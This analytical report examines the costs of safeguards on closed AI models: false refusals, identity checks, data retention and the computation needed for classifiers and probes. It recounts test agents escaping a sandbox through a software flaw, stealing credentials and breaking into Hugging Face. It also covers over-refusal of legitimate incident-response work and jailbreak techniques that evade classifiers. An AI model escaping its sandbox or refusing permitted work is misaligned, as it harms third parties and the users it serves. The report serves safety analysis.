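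This is right about anything an open-weight model can already do, but it doesn't apply to the abilities that only closed models have, which were considerable this spring and summer. Monitoring also has limits, because a developer can ban an attacker who has obtained a working exploit but can't take the exploit back. Saxe wrote in July that the crisis predicted by supporters of restriction hadn't happened. But no open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos Preview by then, so one would also expect a quiet few months if the restrictions were working.

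The Hugging Face case is a good argument for vetting defenders before they need help, because a company under attack can't wait for someone to review its application. The case gives little reason to remove the safeguards for everybody, since Hugging Face could have had an exemption.

The third objection concerns power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure but now also need access to the best models, so the developers help decide which firms succeed. The Stimson Center article raises concerns about government power too. The June order followed a public dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over military use of Claude, so some people suspected a political motive. The article also argues that restrictions distract from repairing weak infrastructure. While tightening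 control of models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The Stimson article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. Competition is a partial answer, because a firm that Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI or Google. But a foreign defender cannot turn to another American developer if Washington restricts them all. Competition also does not stop a developer from favouring its own customers. An independent body that set the admission rules and heard appeals would help prevent such favouritism. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the best place for this work in the medium term, but the companies still run their own programmes.

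The objection about power seems the hardest of the three to answer, because it applies even when a programme works well. The other two are mostly complaints that programmes are slow or narrow, which a developer can fix.

### Signs that a programme is failing

- Slow vetting. A security researcher who writes for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude one morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. One case doesn't show how long people usually wait, so a developer should publish the median, along with the share of applicants it rejects. It also needs a faster route for organisations under attack.
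- Unfixed findings. A backlog is normal in the first weeks, but the number of fixes should then start to catch up with the number of reports. In Anthropic's open-source work it was still falling behind in November. Another bad sign is when reports arrive too late to be useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic told them.
- Leaked credentials. The intrusion through one of Anthropic's vendors showed that vetting only the members themselves isn't enough. Shared accounts and logins that nobody can explain are warnings. So is a developer that can't say which contractors have access.
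- No plan for widening. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. At that point it had admitted about 200 organisations, and GLM-5.3 arrived in less than three months. The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined on 2 June had almost no time to find flaws in their servers and install the fixes before then. A better plan would have admitted some of them in April, alongside the software companies.

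## The cost to users: refusals, weaker answers and identity checks

Safeguards on closed-weight models inconvenience many people who have done nothing wrong. Security professionals and biologists bear most of this cost, because their ordinary work can look like preparation for an attack. The friction takes several forms:

- False refusals. A safeguard blocks a legitimate request, and the user loses the answer or spends time rewording the question.
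- Fallback. The service passes a flagged request to a weaker model, so the user gets an answer but probably a worse one.
- Delay. Someone who needs an exemption has to wait for the developer to grant it, which hurts most in an emergency.
- Identity checks. Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their work. This is presumably easy for a bank's security team and harder for students, freelancers and volunteers, who have no employer to vouch for them.
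- Data retention. The developer keeps a record of what its customers ask. Hospitals, banks and law firms have the most to lose, because they hold other people's secrets.

### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious requests are rare, so even a good classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The number of false alarms depends on the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

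Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless questions. That system's successor refused 0.05 percent of harmless questions during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| False-refusal rate | Malicious exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
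|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 of 100 | About 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 95 of 100 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |

Catching the last five malicious exchanges would hardly change the final column. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could block no more than 95 harmless exchanges, or about one in 105,000. The result also depends on how many exchanges are assumed to be malicious. With 1,000 instead of 100, about 16 percent of flags would be correct at the lower rate.

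A classifier can be worth having even if nearly all its flags are wrong. At the lower rate, it blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for every malicious one it stops. If each false refusal wastes five minutes, users lose about four and a half hours in total for each malicious request stopped. That loss is easy to justify if the request would have helped someone shut down a hospital. At the higher rate, users lose about 33 hours, which is harder to justify if many of the malicious requests are minor.

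However, the developer can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent. Even at the lower rate, if every exchange came from a different person, a developer that banned everyone its classifier flagged would ban about 53 innocent customers for each attacker.

### How an average hides the people affected

An overall false-refusal rate of 0.05 percent can mean a much higher rate for security workers, because the average includes requests that have nothing to do with security. Suppose that security work makes up 1 percent of the traffic and that all the false refusals fall on it. In 10 million exchanges, 5,000 false refusals would then fall on 100,000 security exchanges, so security workers would have 5 percent of their legitimate requests blocked. At an overall rate of 0.38 percent, they would have 38 percent blocked.

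An analyst who sends 20 requests a day, each with a 5 percent chance of being refused, will get at least one refusal on 64 percent of days. In practice, refusals are probably more unevenly spread. Someone who studies malware may get them all day, while a colleague who configures firewalls rarely sees one.

Anthropic's two rates come from classifiers aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of how classifiers affect security workers. The rate for cyber classifiers could be much higher, because attackers and defenders often need the same help. In OpenAI's own test, for example, its general model completed almost none of the advanced security requests.

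Figures for all traffic can't show how badly one profession is affected. A more useful test would be to run a few thousand real requests from one group, such as people who respond to break-ins, through the public model and report the share refused for each kind of task. A developer could do this with requests from users it has already vetted.

### What users of Fable 5 met

Anthropic has described the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of its restricted Mythos 5, in unusual detail. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

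| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
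| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and explains that it also weakens jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers only unlocks requests that were probably harmless. Fable 5 has a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

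The safeguards that inconvenience users also give them some protection. According to Anthropic, an outside tester sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection, and the model complied with none of them, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Outsiders also spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would work across many kinds of request, and didn't find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

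The service tells users when it passes their request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said such transfers happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions at launch. The 5 percent figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent above, because it counts whole sessions and includes correct flags. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags were randomly distributed among them, 5 percent of sessions would equal about 0.26 percent of exchanges.

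Some security workers had a much worse experience. Rob T. Lee, head of AI and research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. He was one person running early tests, but Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so the classifiers were not working as intended. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

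Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on some AI development work. A hidden safeguard is worse for the user than a refusal, because someone who doesn't know about it may trust a poor answer or wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. Anthropic hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so making one robust takes longer. Within days, the company apologised and switched to a visible fallback (statement quoted in Willison, 2026).

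Anthropic then adjusted the safeguards several times:

- On 1 July, when Fable 5 returned after the export-control order, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers more than 99 percent of the time. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.
- On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed its definition of dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests.
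- In September, it changed the cyber safeguards so that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interruptions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). One company founder, Joseph Perla, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

The July change seems to have been bad for users overall. Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. But every other model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Programmers therefore got more false alarms so that Fable 5 would withhold something attackers could easily get elsewhere. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic if it helped persuade the government to lift the order.

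Specialists gained little from the August change, even though the average improved. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked. After the change, patients could ask about their test results, students could get help with coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

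### Privacy and proof of identity

Anthropic at first required all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time staff looked at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Nothing changed for people with ordinary consumer accounts, because the company already kept their conversations.

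The data retention requirement made the models unusable for some organisations. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because of privacy rules. Being unable to use a model at all is a greater loss than a false refusal, which withholds one answer.

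Records help the developer catch attackers and also find and correct false refusals. A developer that keeps no records has to judge each request largely on its own, so it may have to block more requests to be equally safe. Complete privacy for users therefore conflicts with keeping refusals low.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for ways to detect misuse without storing customers' data themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow warning signal. According to The Stack, Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a design in which data stays on machines the customer controls and Anthropic's automated systems monitor it there. CX Today reports that Anthropic dropped its 30-day data retention requirement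 less than three months after launch.

These designs probably give up some protection. If nearly all flags are false alarms, someone has to read the conversation to identify the real attacks, and a narrow signal may not contain enough information for that. Monitoring on a customer's own machines also assumes that the customer won't interfere with it, which is reasonable for a large bank but less so for an unknown company.

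Identity checks take time. Under the June export-control order, Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot. Checking users in advance is less disruptive, but only frequent users have much reason to apply for an exemption. Suppose an application takes an hour and each false refusal wastes five minutes. An analyst who sends 20 requests a day and has 5 percent of them wrongly refused would save that hour in about 12 working days. A small company's only technician, who does security work a few times a year, may never save it. Exemptions therefore leave most of the remaining inconvenience with occasional users.

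### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) says it trained or configured the models to refuse less and ran them without the classifiers it uses for customers, so that the test would show their full ability. The models worked as agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, where they could install software only through an internal service called Artifactory.

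On 8 July, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to their tasks and set out to get them. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

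One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used the credentials and newly discovered flaws to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then wanted AI models to read the log and help work out what the agents had done, which credentials they had touched, and which actions were decoys. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff had to submit real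 attack commands and exploit code, and that the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

They switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, they used GLM-5.2 to copy the attacker's decoding scheme and recovered about four times as many leaked secrets as their first automated scan found.

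Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models.

Anthropic's list of benign uses for Fable 5 includes log analysis and incident response, so at least that model's refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. Falling back to a weaker model didn't solve the problem, since Hugging Face reported refusals from Opus as well as Fable.

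The case is weak evidence that restrictions help attackers, though critics of safeguards have used it to argue this. The attack used closed-weight models whose own developer had switched off their safeguards, so it did not depend on open weights or a jailbreak. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The lack of safeguards contributed to the attack, although overly broad safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

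A single case can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders or how much harm results. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to cope because, as Tech Trenches points out, its business is hosting models and it has the hardware and engineers to set one up at short notice. A hospital in the same position might have had to read the log by hand.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model and set it up on their own machines before they need it. This is sensible for a company that can afford it, but buying the hardware is only part of the work. Tech Trenches argues that the larger task is connecting the model to the company's logs, alerts and code, and making sure that whoever is on call overnight can use it.

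### Ways to reduce the friction

A developer can reduce false refusals by making its classifiers more accurate, which takes time but gives up no protection, or by making them less strict, which lets more harmful requests through. Narrowing the definition of a harmful request can involve both. For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that describe harmful and harmless requests, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous research. But the update reduced the safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier is now more likely to reach something harmful.

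Some narrower definitions of what to block depend on what other models can do. Fable 5 is meant to block the discovery of a flaw only if other widely available models couldn't find it. This avoids refusals that protect nobody, but the developer has to keep testing its competitors' models. If the developer overestimates those models, it gives attackers an ability that other widely available models lack.

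Graded responses let the model give part of an answer. For example, it might explain how a flaw works and how to fix it but decline to write the exploit, which is enough for many defenders. But an attacker can ask for harmless-looking pieces and put them together. Anthropic found that its earlier classifiers were vulnerable to a version of this, in which attackers scattered a harmful question through a body of code and told the model to reassemble it.

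When flagged requests fall back to a weaker model, a false alarm gives the user a worse answer instead of none, so the developer can flag more requests. But attackers also get the weaker model's help. How much this matters depends on the gap between the two models, which can change. Fable 5's biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and to the newer Opus 5 by August. A developer that upgrades its fallback model should therefore test again how much that model would help an attacker.

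Verified exemptions suit professions that receive most of the false alarms. If vetted users account for 80 percent of the 5,000 false alarms in the earlier example, exempting them cuts the number to 1,000 and raises the share of correct flags from 1.9 to 8.7 percent, without any change for other users. This assumes that no attacker gets an exemption. One who does, by lying on the form or stealing an account, meets far less resistance. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers verified biologists less restrictive safeguards for biology.

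Appeals let a user ask a person to overrule the classifier. They work best when false refusals are already rare. If one in ten wrongly blocked users appeals and each review takes ten minutes, 10 million exchanges produce about 83 hours of review at a false-refusal rate of 0.05 percent and more than 600 hours at 0.38 percent. Attackers can appeal too, and a tired reviewer may believe them. An appeal decided the next morning is also little use to a company that still has an intruder in its network. Successful appeals do give the developer examples of its classifier's mistakes to use in retraining.

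## The cost in computation: classifiers, probes and monitoring

Refusal training requires computation once, when the developer trains the model, whereas a classifier requires it for every request it checks, so the total grows with use. Someone who runs an open-weight model without safeguards avoids this extra computation.

The bill has three parts:

- Computation. The chips that run the classifier could be answering other requests.
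- Delay. If the service waits for the classifier before showing an answer, the user waits too.
- Staff time. People have to investigate some of the flagged conversations.

A developer can often reduce one of these by accepting more of another or by accepting less protection. For example, a service that checks conversations overnight adds no delay, but any harmful answer reaches the user before it is checked.

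### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and to block. It then used Claude to generate many example requests and answers from the list, and trained the classifiers on them.

In a two-month test of the prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But it refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computation to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

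In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of its classifiers for a week, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The test was harder for the classifiers than real use would be, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could repair them in a real product.

### How the newer system works

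*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the added computation to about 1 percent by January 2026.

The original classifiers examined the request and the answer separately, and attackers had learned to make each look harmless on its own. The researchers first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request as the model writes it. This gave better protection but used 50 percent more computation than the pair, because a larger model was now checking the answers.

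Next they arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first checks everything, and the second, which uses about three times as much compute, checks only what the first flags. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. About 10 percent of the traffic went to the second stage, and the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, since the newer second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold on its own.

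The largest saving came from replacing the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the service normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A high *z* suggests harmful content. The main model has already computed the activations, so this sum is the only extra work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

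One odd word can produce a high score by accident, so the system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. The training method also concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores, because harmful conversations often begin harmlessly and the probe would otherwise learn to flag their harmless openings.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe caught nearly as many jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Those false positives are a good reason not to let the probe block anything by itself.

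When the probe flags an exchange, the second-stage classifier checks it, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers agree more often, so combining them helped less.

In the month of real traffic that gave the 0.05 percent refusal rate, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, which therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 it received.

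| System | Computation, relative to the separate classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the separate classifiers add 23.7 percent to the main model's computation, a classifier that needs 3.5 percent as much as they do adds about 0.8 percent. This fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add nearly 5 percent to a model that takes a fifth as much computation to run.

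### How well it resisted attack

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of criteria for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

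The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

Finding only one vulnerability doesn't show that the new system is stronger than the old one. At the rate they found vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers, the testers would have expected to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. But the result makes it unlikely that the researchers reduced computation by making the system much weaker.

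Finding no universal jailbreaks in a paid test is also only weak evidence that none exist. The testers found none in the earlier two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. All these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, so they provide little evidence about hacking.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of checking an exchange is

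average cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

In Anthropic's two-classifier cascade, the first stage used a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on 10 percent of the traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit for each exchange it checks, the average across all traffic is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the compute went to the initial screening of ordinary conversations, so replacing the first stage with a probe that needs almost no compute saved a great deal.

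The newer system escalates 5.5 percent of exchanges to a second-stage classifier. If that classifier uses 25 percent as much compute as the main model (an illustrative figure), it adds 5.5 percent of 25 percent, or about 1.4 percent, plus the tiny amount the probe uses. Running the classifier on every exchange would add 25 percent. The 1.4 percent figure assumes that flagged exchanges are of average length; if they are twice as long, it doubles to about 2.8 percent.

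For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference (again an illustrative figure), an overhead of 23.7 percent is $237 million and an overhead of 1 percent is $10 million. The higher cost would give the developer a strong reason to drop the safeguard as soon as a competitor offered a similar model without one, while the lower cost is a fairly minor consideration.

The developer can change the share of exchanges the probe escalates to the classifier by adjusting the probe's threshold. Escalating 20 percent would catch more attacks but raise the cost in the example to 5 percent, or $50 million. If the threshold is too high, more attacks will bypass the classifier. A system whose probe escalates only 90 percent of attacks can stop at most 90 percent, however good the classifier is.

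### Designs from other developers

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with another model of similar capability could double the cost of the service. Their best probes detected these requests about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

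Unlike Anthropic's cascade, theirs accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. The combination of the probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The margins of error are wide, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving in computation. The researchers also studied only users' prompts, so the results don't cover harm that becomes clear only in the answer.

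OpenAI's design uses more computation than Anthropic's. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out conversations on a sensitive subject, such as biology, and a larger model, Safety Reasoner, that reviews them against a written policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of all computation, equivalent to adding 19 percent to the computation used for everything else. The figure includes checks on images and video, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1 percent.

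In return, OpenAI can change its rules by editing the policy, without training a new classifier. It often launches a model with strict rules and heavy checking, then relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. That seems a sensible use of money, since a developer knows least about a model's misuse in the first weeks after launch. But a first stage that selects by subject works badly for specialist customers. If a drug company asks only about biology, the first stage escalates close to 100 percent of the company's requests, and the cascade saves almost nothing.

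Reflection AI, an American developer, published a third approach in November 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a somewhat larger probe trained for the company's Beam model. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current word. It detected 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in agents' work when its threshold was set to flag at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, given the same cyber policy and asked to judge each passage, detected 72.7 percent.

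That threshold is far too loose for a system that refuses whatever it flags. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the probe detected only 65 percent of harmful passages. It raised false alarms much less often on 3,217 ordinary programming sessions, flagging 0.56 percent at the looser setting and 0.09 percent at the stricter one. A developer could therefore use the looser setting to select conversations for a second check, as Anthropic does. Language models were also better than the probe at judging isolated requests when the limit on false alarms was low, which is another reason to keep the second check.

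### Delay

A probe that needs little arithmetic can still slow a service down. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown with 64 people using Beam at once, and held back each piece of an answer until the probe had scored it. When the probe ran on the same four chips as the model, total output fell by 4.8 percent, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Someone chatting with the model would hardly notice the delay, but an agent that calls the model 200 times in a row would lose about 19 seconds.

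Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6 percent, but using five chips instead of four lowers output per chip by about a fifth. Unless the fifth chip can also monitor other copies of the model, running the probe on the same four chips as the model gives much more output per chip.

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a description of an open-source tool for running probes, gives an approximate formula for the delay that one probe adds to each token:

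added delay = number of activations checked × (time to copy one + time to score it)

If the probe checks three layers, and copying and scoring each take 0.1 milliseconds per layer, it adds 0.6 milliseconds per token, or 0.6 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. The operator can set a time limit, but must then decide what happens when the probe exceeds it. Letting the answer continue unchecked may give attackers a reason to overload the system, while stopping it means legitimate users lose their work whenever the service is busy. In vLLM, a popular program for running models, waiting for one user's probe also delays every other request in the same batch.

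Even a real-time monitor may react too late. Of the 2,828 harmful sessions in Reflection AI's test, the probe missed 168 and flagged another 795 only after the first harmful passage. So in about a third of these sessions, the user could have received something harmful before the service intervened.

### Review after the fact

A service can avoid the delay by showing the answer immediately and checking it later. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner this way. In Khatri's tool, a probe that falls behind in this mode discards some data by default, so heavy traffic makes monitoring less complete but doesn't slow the model.

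Later review also takes less computation because the developer can check only a sample. Running the illustrative 25-percent classifier on one conversation in ten adds 2.5 percent to computation, even without a first stage. If the classifier recognises every harmful conversation it checks, a user has a 10 percent chance of being caught after one harmful conversation and an 88 percent chance after 20. Sampling is therefore reasonable against a criminal who needs the model's help for weeks, but poor against someone who needs one dangerous answer.

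Anthropic's 2025 article suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them more closely. A service with 100 million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05 percent would produce 50,000 flags daily. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 500 people working eight-hour shifts. Ranking users by how often they trigger a flag lets a much smaller team start with the most likely attackers, although it will miss those who spread their requests over many accounts.

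### Where costs rise again

The 1 percent figure comes from a large company checking individual exchanges for a few well-defined dangers. Monitoring agents can take more computation. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of equal length, and a text classifier rereads the whole session after each one. By the end, the classifier has processed about 50 times as many tokens as the session contains. Reusing stored computation reduces the work, but if the classifier can reuse 85 percent of it, as Alfano and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, it still does about eight times the work of reading the session once. A probe avoids this repeated work because it does the same small amount of computation for each new token.

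Probes can also fail on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that one type, trained on short prompts, missed 88 percent of attacks in very long ones. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times as much computation. They later found a design that trained on short prompts and missed only 3 percent of the attacks in long ones, so the extra computation may be avoidable.

Harm that builds up over several messages remains difficult to detect. Kramár and colleagues found that their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed about 9 percent of short, direct attacks. When a conversation started innocently and became malicious over several turns, the probe missed 26 percent and Flash 14 percent. To catch someone who instead divides a project among many conversations or accounts, the developer has to keep and compare records, which takes more computation and conflicts with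 the privacy some customers demand.

Each new kind of danger also needs its own definitions, examples and tests. Reflection AI trained its cyber probe on more than a million labelled passages, and the probe's accuracy was still improving when the data ran out. The researchers expect to need new data and policies before they can cover biological weapons. If a developer ran five separate cascades, each adding 1.4 percent to computation, together they would add 7 percent. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the developer has to train it again for each new model.

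Small developers pay proportionally more for these safeguards. An engineering team that costs $1 million a year is 0.1 percent of a $1 billion inference budget but 10 percent of a $10 million one. Probes are also awkward to add. Khatri explains that serving programs process pieces of many users' requests together and rearrange them at every step, so a team must first work out which activations belong to which user. Undercurrent does this for some set-ups, but it works with only a narrow range of vLLM versions and doesn't include trained probes.

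OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are an easier starting point for a company without safety engineers. They are open-weight relatives of Safety Reasoner that anyone can download and use with their own policy. OpenAI warns that they can be slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may be more accurate. Their important advantage over probes is that they need only text. A business that builds its product on somebody else's closed model can therefore use them without access to the model's activations.

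## Choosing safeguards when an unguarded alternative exists

Criminals blocked by a closed model's classifiers can download an open-weight model instead. If that model can do the same job, the closed model's safeguard prevents less harm but has the same drawbacks as before. The size of the reduction depends on how many attackers switch and how good their substitute is.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

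Marginal risk is the risk that something adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this idea to ask how much open-weight models increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. A model that only repeats facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia has low marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

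They divide the assessment into six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier misuse studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. Its own assessment, from early 2024, was that open-weight models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. It reported no known case of a malicious user succeeding with one, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assessment is now out of date because open-weight models have improved so much, but the method still works.

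A developer can judge a safeguard on a closed model in the same way, by how much it reduces the harm attackers do, given everything else they can use.

The result depends on the baseline, which is what the developer compares its model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines, including the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose each new model makes some kind of attack 10 percent more likely than the previous model did. Each release looks fairly harmless compared with the one before it, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start.

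*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls the gradual increase "risk creep". It adds that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

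A developer needs two baselines. When deciding whether a safeguard is worth its drawbacks, it should compare its model with the models attackers can already get, since it can't undo what others have released. It should judge whether the total risk has become too high by comparing today's risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

### How much harm a safeguard still prevents

Consider only the attackers whom a safeguard blocks. Let *s* be the share of them who switch to an open-weight model, and let *r* be that model's usefulness to them relative to the closed one, where 1 means equally useful. Then

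share of harm averted = 1 − s·r

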